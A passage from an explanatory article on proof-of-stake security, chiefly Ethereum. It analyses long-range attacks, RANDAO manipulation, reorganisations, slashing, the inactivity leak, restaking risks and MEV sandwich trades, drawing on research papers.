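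Nodes that were running all along aren't fooled, because they refuse to replace finalised blocks. The attack works on new nodes and nodes that have been offline for a long time. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) illustrates the problem with two groups that hold equal resources. One group runs the chain honestly. The other signs its own blocks in private, acting as if it had received nothing from the first group, and publishes them later. A node that arrives afterwards sees two histories, each with no messages from the other group, and can't tell which group was honest. *PoS Blockchains Require Subjectivity to Reach Consensus*, a post on the Stacks forum, reports a proof that no proof-of-stake node in this position can identify the true history without outside information.

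Ethereum limits how quickly validators can exit, which delays when their old keys become dangerous. Whitton's *weak subjectivity* quotes an analysis of an attack that can start from any block once two thirds of the validators active at that block have left. At the current exit limit, two thirds of the staked ether would need about 15 months to leave. Budish and colleagues justify slow withdrawals mathematically, on the grounds that honest users need time to learn of an attack before the attackers can cash out.

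### Checkpoints, disposable keys and dense chains

Ethereum's remedy is a recent checkpoint. A new node gets the fingerprint of a recent finalised block from someone it trusts and rejects any history that doesn't contain that block. The resulting property is called weak subjectivity. As Newman describes it, anyone who starts from a sufficiently recent honest state can work out the present state on their own. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's lead founder, argued for it on the Ethereum Foundation's blog in 2014, writing that the problems of proof of stake were solvable "at a moderate cost".

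The faster validators can leave, the more recent the checkpoint must be. At most about 1.7 million ETH, or 4.4% of the stake, can exit in 30 days. The validators listed in a month-old checkpoint therefore still have at least 95.6% of their coins locked up, and they would lose coins by signing a second history. A node that has been offline for two years has no such assurance.

With evolving keys, a validator's software regularly derives a new signing key from the current one and erases the old one, which can't be recomputed from the new key. A thief who breaks into the computer in 2028 therefore can't sign blocks for 2026. But nobody can check that a validator erased a key. Keeping a copy costs nothing, and the validator might be able to sell it later, so evolving keys protect against theft much better than against sale.

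Chain-density rules, which some later versions of Ouroboros use, compare two histories just after the point where they separate. If about one time slot in twenty normally has a block, validators with 70% of the stake working on one history would produce about 350 blocks in the next 10,000 slots, while an attacker with 30% could produce only about 150. A new node picks the denser chain and needs no checkpoint. The rule fails if the attacker has bought keys that controlled most of the stake at that time, since the false history can then be just as dense. It works best together with evolving keys, and both rely on most validators having deleted old signing keys that they could have kept.

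### Whom a new node has to trust

Poelstra agreed that checkpoints can stop long-range attacks, but argued that they give up what Bitcoin had achieved. A newcomer who sees two histories of the chain has to ask friends, companies or websites which one is real, and governments can pressure those sources or hackers can impersonate them.

Defenders reply that Bitcoin users depend on other people too, as *Nakamoto Consensus Requires Social Coordination and Subjectivity* argues. A newcomer has to get honest software from somewhere. She can't choose between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash by comparing the work behind each chain, since the choice depends on which rules she accepts. Bitcoin Core even sets a minimum for the total work a chain must contain, which its developers raise from time to time. Developers who wanted to rob Ethereum users could do it more easily by shipping code that steals coins than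 by using a false checkpoint.

This reply works for most people. If the checkpoint comes with the software, users don't have to trust anyone new, and anyone who already runs a node can expose a false checkpoint. However, a checkpoint has to be renewed, while a Bitcoin node that has been offline for five years needs only genuine software and a connection to one honest node to find the chain with the most work. The difference matters most to someone whose government controls both her downloads and her internet connection. To feed her a false Bitcoin chain at the current difficulty, the government would have to spend roughly what miners earn, about $189,000 per block. It could give her a false Ethereum history for the price of the old keys. Poelstra was right that proof of stake can't reproduce Bitcoin's trust model, but the title of his first paper claimed more.

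### Withholding a block to bias the lottery

Validators can also profit without signing anything twice. Ethereum chooses block proposers using RANDAO, a procedure that keeps a running random value. The value at the end of an epoch determines who will propose blocks two epochs later. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch, and the protocol mixes a hash of that signature into the value. Each proposer has only one valid signature for the epoch, so she can't try different ones to change the result. But she can withhold her block, which leaves the value unchanged.

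In the middle of an epoch, this choice is useless because later proposers will change the value unpredictably. But the proposer of the last slot can calculate both possible results before deciding. If Alice has the last two slots, she can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, which lets her choose among four results. With the last k slots, she can choose among 2^k results. She loses the reward for each block she withholds.

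Suppose Alice's validators hold 10% of the stake. On average, they get 3.2 of the 32 slots in each epoch, and they get the last slot in one epoch out of ten. She gives up one slot by withholding her block there, so she does it only if it wins her at least two more later. This option gains her about half a slot each time on average, which raises her total by about 1.6%. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, computed the best possible strategy, which also favors slot assignments that give her the last slots of a future epoch. It raises her share of slots from 10% to 10.19%, a gain of 1.9%.

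Even the smallest staker can gain from manipulating Ethereum's lottery, whereas textbook selfish mining is profitable only above a threshold share of mining power. The gains are small unless the staker can also remove other people's blocks.

### Planning a short reorganisation

The planned, or ex ante, reorganisation works because Ethereum counts votes as well as blocks. *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0 by sub-1/3 stakeholders* (Neuder, Moroz and colleagues, 2021) described how someone with 30% of the stake could do it under the rules of the time. The attacker proposes blocks in two consecutive slots and keeps both secret. Honest validators see nothing new and vote for the previous block. In the third slot, an honest proposer builds on that block and gets 70% of the slot's votes. The attacker has voted for the secret branch in all three slots, which gives the branch the equivalent of 90%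 of one slot's votes. When the attacker publishes the branch, everyone moves to it and the honest block becomes an orphan.

The attacker never signs two conflicting messages, so the protocol has nothing to punish. Neuder and colleagues calculated that an attacker with 30% of the stake could remove three blocks in a row about once an hour, for about $2 each time at November 2020 prices. The Ethereum Foundation cited this attack when it proposed changing the rule for choosing between branches.

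Much smaller stakers could do the same if they controlled the timing of messages. An attacker could publish a secret block with a single vote just before honest validators voted on a rival block. Since the rival would have no votes yet, the honest validators would all follow the attacker's block. According to *SoK: Speedy Secure Finality* (2025), removing k blocks this way requires 2k − 1 validators.

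Ethereum's developers responded with proposer boost, which temporarily gives extra weight to a block that arrives on time. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) confirms that the boost is still 40% of the votes in one slot. A secret block with one vote can no longer beat a punctual rival. But Neu, Tas and Tse (2022), in *Two Attacks On Proof-of-Stake GHOST/Ethereum*, soon found a way round the boost, using validators who sign conflicting messages and show them to different nodes. Ethereum's software now ignores votes from validators caught doing this.

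Proposer boost can also help an attacker. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, consider a staker who has the slots on either side of an honest proposer's. The attacker hides the first block, votes for it during two slots, and publishes it in the third together with a new block on top. The new block is on time, so it gets the boost. If α is the attacker's share of the stake, the honest block loses when

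2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α

which holds for any share of 20% or more. Both of the attacker's blocks end up in the chain, so it gives up neither reward. To remove a run of h slots before its next one, the attacker needs this many secret slots in a row beforehand:

a ≥ [h(1 − 2α) − 0.4] / α

A staker with 30% of the stake controls the slots immediately before and after a single honest slot about 450 times a day. A staker with 10% needs four secret slots in a row to remove one block and gets that pattern about once every two weeks.

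*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes a way to attempt longer reorganisations with less than a third of the stake. The attacker proves that it will control most of an upcoming stretch of slots, and tells the validators voting during that stretch which of its blocks to support. They have a reason to comply because a validator earns its voting reward only if a later proposer includes its vote.

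### Gains by share of stake

An attacker who removes the last honest block of an epoch also removes the proposer's contribution to the lottery. Nagy and colleagues calculated how much a staker gains by combining this attack with withholding its own blocks. Their figures appear below, beside Alpturer and Weinberg's for withholding alone.

| Share of stake | Share of slots, withholding only | Withholding and reorganising | Gain over honesty from doing both |
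|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% | 18.7% |

A staker with 30% of the stake who followed this strategy would manipulate the lottery in 38% of epochs. The strategy would also hurt users, because payments in an orphan block go back to the waiting list. Nagy and colleagues estimate that an attacker with a third of the stake would cut the number of transactions Ethereum can process by almost 4%.

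These averages treat every slot as equally valuable, but an attacker may want a specific slot, for example because it expects a very profitable trade then. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) showed how to target one. Starting several epochs earlier, the attacker manipulates the lottery to win slots near the end of an epoch, which let it influence the next lottery, and repeats this until it reaches the target. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a summary of the work, a staker with 28% of the stake would have a 65% chance of seizing any given slot, and a coalition with 33% would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attacker with 28% would miss only about 1.1 of its own slots per manipulation on average, which is easy to mistake for network trouble.

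A validator that doesn't care about the lottery could sell its influence to someone who does. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a program that auctions this influence. The seller reveals its signatures for the last slots, buyers bid for the outcomes they prefer, and the program pays once the seller proves which blocks it published.

The most recent study, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), considers only withholding, in cases where some runs of blocks are worth more than others. When 40% of a missed block's value passes to the next block, a staker with 30% of the stake gains about 5.1%, only slightly more than the 4.8% gained otherwise. In a second model, a run of five or more blocks earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, as it might if the attacker needed several blocks in a row to distort a market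 price. The same staker then gains between 10% and 11%. Alpturer and colleagues chose the bonus as an illustration and note that such profits are currently weak on Ethereum, so the second result mainly shows what could happen if the way validators build blocks changed.

### No sign of it on Ethereum so far

Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's history from September 2022 to October 2024. Lido, a liquid-staking service with about 28% of the stake, had at least the last slot in 47,694 epochs. In 12,883 of the epochs where it published all of its final blocks, Lido would have won more slots by withholding at least one of them.

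Lido missed a final slot in only 80 of the tested epochs. Outsiders can't tell directly whether a single miss was deliberate, because they can't calculate what the missing signature would have done. But deliberate misses should be followed by more slots than expected by chance. Lido won 746 slots in the corresponding later epochs, compared with 752 expected. If it had withheld all of those blocks for profit, it should have won about 150 more than expected, nearly seven times the normal variation.

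Reorganisations leave better evidence because the removed block's signature is already public. The search found two planned reorganisations by Lido's validators near the end of an epoch. Each won them eight slots instead of seven, but two cases are too few to suggest a policy. Nagy and colleagues estimate that Lido passed up 74,782 slots in about 18 months by not manipulating the lottery.

The most likely explanation is practical. Independent companies run Lido's validators, and they would have to coordinate within seconds and keep it secret. A large staker caught orphaning other stakers' blocks could also lose customers. A single company with the same stake would face fewer of these obstacles, and the protocol would not stop it.

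### Repairing the lottery

Longer epochs would reduce the gains in all of Alpturer and colleagues' models, because the last few slots would then decide a smaller part of the future. They also tested a fine for missed slots near the end of an epoch. If κ is the basic fine, missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, missing only the eighth from the end costs 0.14κ, and missing all of the last eight costs 9κ. Home validators who miss 1% or 2% of their slots by accident would pay little. They found fines large enough to remove the incentive, but only tested stakers with 5% to 10% of the stake. They also assumed that honest blocks always stay in the chain. If an attacker removes one, its slot looks empty, so a rule that only counted empty slots would fine the victim.

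Reducing proposer boost would hinder the reorganisations that Nagy and colleagues describe, but would also weaken the defence against secret blocks with few votes. The remaining proposals change the source of randomness. In *Unpredictable RANDAO*, a committee produces each contribution jointly, so a proposer can't calculate the results of her later slots in advance. Someone with the last four slots could choose from 5 outcomes instead of 16. In *EIP-7998*, aryaethn suggests that proposers sign the previous random value together with the epoch number, which would also make their contributions harder to calculate early.

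A verifiable delay function would go further. It is a calculation that takes a fixed time however many computers work on it, but anyone can check the answer quickly. If the protocol ran the final value through one, the last proposer would have to publish or withhold her block before anyone could know the result. Nagy and colleagues consider this a workable way to remove the bias completely, but say it has demanding hardware requirements and is difficult to deploy.

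## Whether confiscating stake deters an attack

An attacker who rents hashrate and fails to rewrite Bitcoin's ledger loses the rent. Ethereum's designers wanted an attacker to lose capital as well. This is possible because a validator's deposit is recorded in the ledger, where the other validators can delete it once they have proof of an offence. This penalty, called slashing, discourages validators from signing both sides of a fork, but its main purpose is to make finalised history expensive to contradict.

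### How conflicting votes prove guilt

A block becomes final only with votes from two thirds of the stake, so if validators finalise two conflicting blocks, at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the stake must have voted for both and is subject to confiscation. More generally, if finality requires a share f of the stake, at least 2f − 1 is subject to confiscation. Raising f from two thirds to 90% would raise this minimum from a third to 80%, but anyone with just over 10% of the stake could then prevent finality by not voting.

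Attackers might try to avoid the penalty by finalising A and B in different epochs, so that nobody votes twice in the same epoch. Every vote names a source, which is a checkpoint already justified, and a target, which is the checkpoint the voter wants to justify next. Suppose validators finalise A with votes from epoch 10 to epoch 11. Attackers can't justify rival checkpoints in those two epochs without double votes, so they have to skip both, for example with votes from epoch 9 to epoch 12. Validators with at least a third of the stake must then have cast both kinds of vote, and Ethereum also forbids a validator from casting one vote that surrounds another in this way. According to the Eth2 Book's *Slashing* chapter, Ethereum also forbids a proposer from signing two different blocks for the same slot.

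Accountable safety is the guarantee that, if conflicting blocks are ever finalised, anyone can identify validators with at least a third of the stake who broke a rule. Slashing does nothing against validators who stay silent, leave out transactions or hide blocks, because these actions produce no contradictory signatures.

### What a slashed validator loses

Any proposer can put the contradictory signatures in a block as evidence. Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, in force since May 2025, the protocol immediately takes 1/4,096 of the offender's balance and pays the proposer the same amount for reporting it. A validator with 32 ETH initially loses 0.0078 ETH. Before the upgrade, the initial loss was 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*.

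The protocol then expels the validator, locks its remaining coins for about 36 days and charges it for missing every vote in that time. At the current total stake, those charges come to about 0.05 ETH. Halfway through the 36 days it also imposes a correlation penalty, which depends on how many other validators committed offences at around the same time. If S is the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence, and T is the total stake, the validator loses this fraction of its balance:

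min(3S, T) / T

| Share of all stake slashed | Fraction of balance lost | Loss for a 32 ETH validator | Loss for all offenders, with 39 million ETH staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01 ETH | 1.2 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH | 11,700 ETH |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ETH | 1.17 million ETH |
| 33% | 99% | 31.7 ETH | 12.7 million ETH |

If two conflicting blocks are both finalised, validators holding at least one third of all stake can be identified as offenders. When offenders hold that much, they lose their entire stake. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) puts the value of all staked ether at roughly $100 billion, so contradicting finalised history should cost attackers at least $33 billion.

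Slashing also makes validators harder to bribe. Small miners are cheap to bribe because the harm from an attack falls on everyone, whether or not a particular miner took part. Under slashing, a validator loses its 32 ETH because of what it signed, so a briber has to offer about that much. Chung and Liu-Zhang cite an argument by Kannan and Deb that this raises the cost of bribery to at least a third of the total stake, as long as the protocol carries out the punishment.

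A validator acting alone faces a much smaller penalty. The validator that accepted a 1 ETH penalty to gain about $20 million from the way transactions were arranged would now lose about 0.06 ETH, including penalties for missed votes. The current rules are lenient towards operators who make isolated mistakes, and that leniency also applies to a validator that steals alone.

### Slashings so far

By June 2026 Ethereum had slashed 573 validators in 151 incidents, according to Rated's *Slashings* page. The confiscated coins were about 0.001% of all staked ether. People staking on their own ran 227 of the slashed validators, the exchange Kraken ran 108, and the financial company Bitcoin Suisse ran 99.

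Nearly all of these slashings were accidents. The Eth2 Book attributes all but one, as far as could be determined, to running the same validator's keys on two computers at once, perhaps to keep a backup ready. The exception came from an attack on a service that passes blocks to proposers.

In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators in one day, most of them connected to the staking company Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) attributed the slashings to operator error, not the software. CryptoSlate estimated the losses at more than $52,000 by assuming that each validator lost 0.3 ETH, as one of them had. Under the current rules, 0.3 ETH is the initial penalty for a validator with about 1,230 ETH. A validator with 32 ETH would initially have lost about $34.

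The largest slashing incident involved 77 validators. If each had 32 ETH, the correlation penalty would be about 0.006 ETH per validator under today's rules, and the older rules rounded such small sums down to zero. Past incidents show that other validators detect and report offences, but they provide little evidence about whether slashing deters attacks, because nobody has yet tried to finalise two conflicting histories on Ethereum.

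### Draining validators who don't vote

Ethereum also takes coins from validators who have signed nothing wrong. If more than a third of the stake stops voting, no new block can become final, and after four epochs the inactivity leak begins. As the Eth2 Book's *Inactivity leak* chapter explains, each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every epoch in which it fails to vote correctly and on time, and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it succeeds. In each epoch it loses

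score × balance / 2²⁶

If a validator stays offline for t epochs, its score reaches 4t and its balance shrinks to about e^(−t²/2²⁵) of the original. It loses 0.15% of its balance in the first day, 7% in a week and 39% in 18 days. If 40% of the stake goes offline, the remaining 60% reaches a two-thirds majority after about two weeks, when each offline validator has lost a quarter of its coins.

The first leak on Ethereum's main network came in May 2023, when software trouble delayed finality for nine epochs. The penalties totalled about 28 ETH, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*.

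Budish calculated that deliberately stopping finality would cost an attacker 0.09% of the honest validators' stake for a day, 4.68% for a week and 20.53% for two weeks. If honest validators held 26 million ETH, that would be about 23,000, 1.2 million and 5.3 million ETH. Repeated short interruptions would cost far less than one long one, because the penalty grows with the square of an interruption's length. Once finality returns, a voting validator's inactivity score falls by 17 per epoch, so an attacker who stopped voting for a day could bring the score back to zero by voting normally for about six hours. Fourteen one-day interruptions separated this way would cost about 1.3% of the honest stake.

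An attacker could also turn the penalties against other validators. It might flood their internet connections or leave their votes out of its blocks, so that they appear absent and lose coins. Some would stop staking, and those who remained would earn more, since Ethereum pays a higher rate of return when people stake fewer coins. If a quarter of the stake left, the rate would rise by about 15%. The Eth2 Book calls this a discouragement attack. To make it more expensive, the protocol pays nobody for voting during a leak, so the attacker loses income too.

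The leak also creates an exception to accountable safety. Suppose a network failure divides honest validators into two equal halves that can't communicate. On each half's copy of the ledger, the other half appears absent and loses stake. According to *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, the two halves finalise different histories after about three weeks, even though no validator has broken a rule.

*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) studies attackers who can reach both halves of a split network. Voting on both sides brings about conflicting finality sooner. By the paper's formulas, it would take an attacker with 20% of the stake about two weeks, and one with 33% about two days. The double votes would expose the attacker when the network recovered, but they would come from less than a third of the stake.

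A more cautious attacker could vote on each side in alternate epochs, so that its votes never contradict each other. It would lose coins more slowly than the stranded validators, so its share would grow. If it started with 30% and the protocol ejected all the stranded validators after three weeks, it would have about 40% on each side, enough to block finality. But Ethereum can't eject so many at once. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* shows that most offline validators continue to lose coins even when their balances are well below the ejection threshold. At the current exit limit of 256 ETH per epoch, the attacker's share would stay near 31%. An attacker that started with 33% would still pass one third after about ten days.

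Pavloff and colleagues consider these attacks unlikely, mainly because they take so long. The operators on the two sides could call each other within hours.

### Punishing only the attackers

Losing a third of the stake would be a better deterrent than a crash in the coin's price, because a crash also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Budish and colleagues formalize this difference by calling a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if anyone who contradicts confirmed history loses capital while honest participants' capital keeps its value. The definition does not count whatever the attacker stole.

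Suppose attackers stake 40 coins and honest validators stake 60, with each coin worth $100. If an attack halves the price, the attackers lose $2,000 and the honest validators lose $3,000. If the protocol instead deletes 34 of the attackers' coins and the price holds, the attackers lose $3,400 and the honest validators lose nothing. Only the deletion satisfies the definition. Changing Bitcoin's hash function after an attack would not satisfy it, because the change would make honest miners' machines worthless along with the attackers'.

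Budish and colleagues proved that Bitcoin can't guarantee punishment for an attacker with half the hashrate while sparing honest miners. Bitcoin has to keep confirming payments however many miners disappear. If half of them build a rival chain in private, a newcomer can't later tell which half was honest, so any rule that punished the attackers would punish honest miners if the roles were reversed. The same proof covers proof-of-stake systems that use a longest-chain rule and keep going when most validators are absent. Ethereum avoids the problem by requiring votes from two thirds of all registered stake before a block becomes final, so no block can become final while more than a third of the stake is absent. Budish and colleagues see Ethereum's inactivity leak, which reduces the stake of absent validators when finality stalls, as a way of enforcing the assumption that honest validators take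 part.

Even if all validators participate, an attacker may escape punishment when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Suppose there are three groups with equal stakes, one dishonest and two honest, and the honest groups can't reach each other. The dishonest group tells each honest group that it has heard nothing from the other, then helps each confirm its own payments. The dishonest validators can then withdraw and sell their coins before the honest groups compare ledgers. Budish and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee any punishment in these conditions if the attacker has a third of the stake.

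They designed a proof-of-stake protocol that has the property against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake, assuming that every honest validator is active and that messages arrive within a known time, which can be days or weeks during an attack. Honest validators have to obtain proof of guilt before the attackers cash out, then agree on a new ledger without the attackers' coins. The protocol uses three rounds of voting instead of the usual two because with two the proof may arrive too late.

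The two-thirds limit comes from the last step, the vote on the recovery. If an attacker with 60% of the stake finalises conflicting blocks, this incriminates at least 33.3 percentage points of the attacker's stake. The attacker then has at most 26.7 points left to vote with, against 40 honest ones. An attacker with 70% could have 36.7 points left against 30, and could block its own punishment. Protocols can be designed to punish larger attackers, but they are interrupted more often. For example, a protocol that stops whenever 10% of the stake is absent can punish attackers with up to 90%.

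Ethereum resembles this protocol but isn't identical to it, so the proof doesn't show that Ethereum has the property. The proof's assumption about delays seems easier to meet than the one about participation. At the current exit limit, a third of the stake takes more than seven months to leave, and it is hard to imagine honest validators failing to learn of two conflicting ledgers for that long. The participation assumption is harder to meet because some honest validators are always offline. The definition also covers only contradictions in the ledger, so even the ideal protocol could not punish a group that only censored payments or stopped voting.

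### When the offenders control the punishment

Supporters of slashing usually argue that a would-be attacker can't safely look for accomplices. To find out whether others will join, a validator has to sign two conflicting blocks, and it loses its stake if nobody follows. Chung and Liu-Zhang challenged this argument in September 2026, arguing that validators could declare their willingness to attack before anyone breaks a rule. They would then attack together if enough were willing, and otherwise do nothing and keep their stake.

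A slashing penalty takes effect only when a finalised block contains the evidence. A large enough coalition decides what goes into those blocks, so it can leave the evidence out until its members have withdrawn their coins. An ordinary borrower can't avoid losing collateral this way because the bank holds it and the courts enforce the contract.

In the model, each coalition member gains ε from a successful attack and would lose its stake s if slashed. If too few validators join, each member's payoff is zero, and if enough join, it is ε. No member ever loses s, so validators have a reason to join for any positive gain, however large their stakes. Rewarding members who inform on the others doesn't necessarily help, since the coalition can require deposits that everyone forfeits if the protocol slashes anyone. Chung and Liu-Zhang also argue that the protocol couldn't punish validators for anonymously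 declaring interest without risking punishing honest ones.

The result shows that an attack can be an equilibrium, but so can honesty, because a validator gains nothing by declaring an interest if nobody else does. The coalition must also be larger than the one needed to break safety. Just over a third of the stake can finalise two histories if it controls message timing, but this coalition must be able to finalise or exclude whatever it likes, which takes about two thirds of the stake on Ethereum.

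The model leaves out any fall in the coin's price. A coalition with two thirds of a $100 billion stake would lose $3.3 billion if the price fell by 5%, so it would have to steal more than that to profit. The prospect of this loss may not deter a small member whose own decision barely affects the outcome, but it would matter to a company with a tenth of the stake.

The model also lets all coalition members withdraw together at the end of a fixed period, which Ethereum's exit queue prevents. A coalition with 80% of today's stake would have 31.2 million ETH. If honest validators stayed, the coalition would lose its majority once 23.4 million ETH had left, which would take more than 13 months. The 7.8 million ETH still locked up would then be open to punishment. No member would want to be among the last to leave, and users would have more than a year to react.

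Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised and accept that slashing may still be useful against careless operators. Their argument concerns only penalties that the protocol applies automatically. They say outside intervention may be the only effective remedy once such a coalition has attacked.

### Recovery by the community

Ethereum's users could respond to a successful attack by agreeing on a branch that the attackers don't control. Developers would release software that follows this branch, and exchanges and other companies would have to adopt it. A new rule could delete the attackers' stake on the branch, or the inactivity leak could drain it. If the attackers had 60% of the stake and didn't validate on the branch, the other 40% would reach a two-thirds majority after roughly four weeks, by which time the attackers would have lost about two thirds of their coins there.

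If Bitcoin's users ignored an attacker's chain, the attacker could attack again the next day with the same machines, unless users also changed the hash function at honest miners' expense. On Ethereum, users could delete the attacker's coins, so a second attack would require another large purchase. This is proof of stake's clearest advantage after a majority attack, though it depends on people agreeing about who was guilty. Conflicting signatures would prove guilt, but validators accused of censorship could blame the network or low fees. A group able to delete an attacker's coins could also delete an unpopular owner's.

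In early 2025, a configuration error in widely used software led many validators on Holešky, an Ethereum test network, to vote for an invalid chain during a trial of the Pectra upgrade. The chain was justified but not finalised, according to EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report*. Validators who had voted for it couldn't simply switch chains, because their software stops them from casting votes that could get them slashed. Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet* reported that developers planned a coordinated slashing to clear the invalid chain.

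Finality returned on 10 March, after two weeks. In *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, Beiko and Havel (2025) credit operators with coordinating a move to the correct chain until enough of them were voting on it. Conditions were easy because the coins were worthless and nobody was resisting. Beiko acknowledged that the method wouldn't be viable on the main network, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum grapples with unexpected Holesky setback in Pectra upgrade testing*.

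The episode also shows how penalties could hurt honest validators. If the same fault led two thirds of the main network to finalise an invalid chain, validators who switched back to the valid chain too soon would risk slashing, and those who waited would lose coins to the inactivity leak.

Solana, another large proof-of-stake blockchain, has relied on community action from the start. After an attack, honest participants would agree to restart the network and remove the offender's stake. They can judge each case separately, but they have to organise the response after the damage is done. Helius, which provides services for Solana, reports that the network has never slashed a validator.

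### Hedged, borrowed and restaked coins

An attacker can offset a fall in the value of its stake by betting against ether's price, but the bet doesn't replace confiscated coins. Suppose an attacker stakes $33 billion of ether and bets the same amount against it. If the attack lowers the price by 20% and the protocol confiscates the whole stake, the bet pays $6.6 billion and the attacker still loses $26.4 billion, minus anything it stole. If the attacker censors payments instead, the protocol doesn't confiscate the stake, and the bet covers the whole loss from the fall in price. Confiscation therefore still deters a hedged attacker from contradicting the ledger, but the threat of a price collapse doesn't. A $33 billion hedge would also be hard to arrange. Budish put outstanding ether futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges at about $9.5 billion in April 2024.

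Borrowed coins are more dangerous if the borrower can avoid repaying the debt. A lender who demands collateral worth more than the loan passes the loss from slashing back to the borrower. Customers who let a company stake their coins usually have no such protection, so they lose the deposit if the company attacks and is slashed, although the company can lose its business.

Restaking lets validators pledge coins that already secure Ethereum to other services, such as systems that move tokens between blockchains. Those services can also confiscate the coins if a validator breaks their rules. The validators earn extra income and the services avoid raising their own capital, but each coin can be confiscated only once.

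Suppose validators pledge the same $10 million to three services and could steal $4 million from each. Robbing one service would lose them more stake than they gained, but robbing all three at once would bring in $12 million. The services therefore can't judge their safety separately. Durvasula and Roughgarden's *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) defines a network as secure with slack γ if the stake needed for any possible attack is at least 1 + γ times what the attack would bring in.

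Without slack, an accident can start a chain of attacks. If the validators could steal $3 million from each service, or $9 million in total, their $10 million would be just enough to deter them. After an error that cost them $2 million, robbing all three would pay. They would then lose their remaining stake, and any other service that relied on it would be exposed in turn. Durvasula and Roughgarden proved that slack limits the damage. If an initial shock destroys a fraction ψ of the stake, the total loss can't exceed

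(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

With 10% slack, a loss of 0.1% of the stake can therefore grow to at most 1.1%. But *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) points out that a service's safety may depend on any number of other services, run by people its own managers may never have dealt with. It also describes networks in which the worst chain of attacks destroys all the stake.

When a service confiscates only part of a stake, an attacker may also be able to lower the penalty by changing how the stake is divided among identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes that dividing a stake among several identities that behave identically should never change the total penalty. Ethereum's slashing penalties meet this standard because they are proportional to balance, so ten validators with 32 ETH each lose as much in total as one with 320 ETH. A fixed initial penalty, which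 Ethereum researchers proposed as one option before the 2025 upgrade, would have charged the ten validators ten times as much in total as the one.

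## Profits from ordering, delaying and excluding transactions

Whoever assembles a block decides which waiting transactions go in and in what order. Bitcoin pool operators have this power because they control the templates, but a payment's position in a block rarely matters to the person sending it. On Ethereum, people trade through programs stored on the ledger, and the price each person gets depends on who traded just before. Whoever assembles the block can therefore make money from these choices beyond what the protocol pays. The profit available from them is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

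### One sandwich trade

Many Ethereum trades go through a pool, a program that holds two kinds of coin and swaps one for the other. A common pricing rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, and Alice wants to buy tokens with 20 ETH. Ignoring the pool's fee, she should receive

1,000,000 − (1,000 × 1,000,000) / 1,020 = 19,608 tokens

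The price may change before her order reaches a block, so she sets it to cancel if she would get fewer than 19,000. While the order waits in public, a trader's bot finds it and places one trade just before it and another just after.

| Step | ETH in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trades | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| The bot spends 16 ETH | 1,016 | 984,252 | The bot gets 15,748 tokens |
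| Alice spends 20 ETH | 1,036 | 965,251 | Alice gets 19,001 tokens |
| The bot sells its tokens | 1,019.37 | 980,999 | The bot gets 16.63 ETH |

The bot's owner gains 0.63 ETH, and Alice gets 3.1% fewer tokens than she would have without the bot. A typical pool fee of 0.3% per trade would reduce the owner's gain by about 0.1 ETH, but the sandwich would still be worth about ten times the roughly 0.05 ETH of new coins that the protocol pays a proposer for a block.

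Alice could protect herself by insisting on at least 19,500 tokens. The bot could then spend only 2.8 ETH before pushing her below her limit, and would gain 0.11 ETH before fees. But ordinary price movements would also cancel her order more often.

Some MEV is useful to other people. If a token is cheaper in one pool than in another, a trader can buy it in the first and sell it in the second, which brings the prices together. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* (2026) contrasts this useful arbitrage with sandwich trades. Both give validators income that depends on the order of transactions.

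### Bidding wars and rewritten blocks

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) described how bots competed for these profits when Ethereum still used proof of work. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so two bots that spotted the same opportunity would keep raising their fees until a miner found a block. The loser often paid too, because its transaction still entered the block and used computation before failing. In the paper's model of this bidding, bots can do better by raising their bids in small steps than by bidding as aggressively as possible.

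The fees from these auctions went to miners, but a miner could try to take the whole trading profit by rewriting past blocks. Daian and colleagues called this a time-bandit attack. The attacker mines a competing branch from a block before a profitable trade, takes the trade for themselves in that branch, and uses the profit to pay for the hashrate. Unlike a double-spender, the attacker doesn't need to find an exchange that will accept a large deposit, because the profitable trade is already in the ledger.

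By Budish's figures, the cheapest majority attack that replaces six blocks costs 11.7 block rewards. Ethereum paid miners 2 ETH per block from early 2019, so the attack would have cost about 23 ETH before the attacker collected any rewards. Any trading profit above 23 ETH in those six blocks would have covered the cost. But the attacker would still have needed to obtain the hashrate, which was much harder to rent for Ethereum than for small coins.

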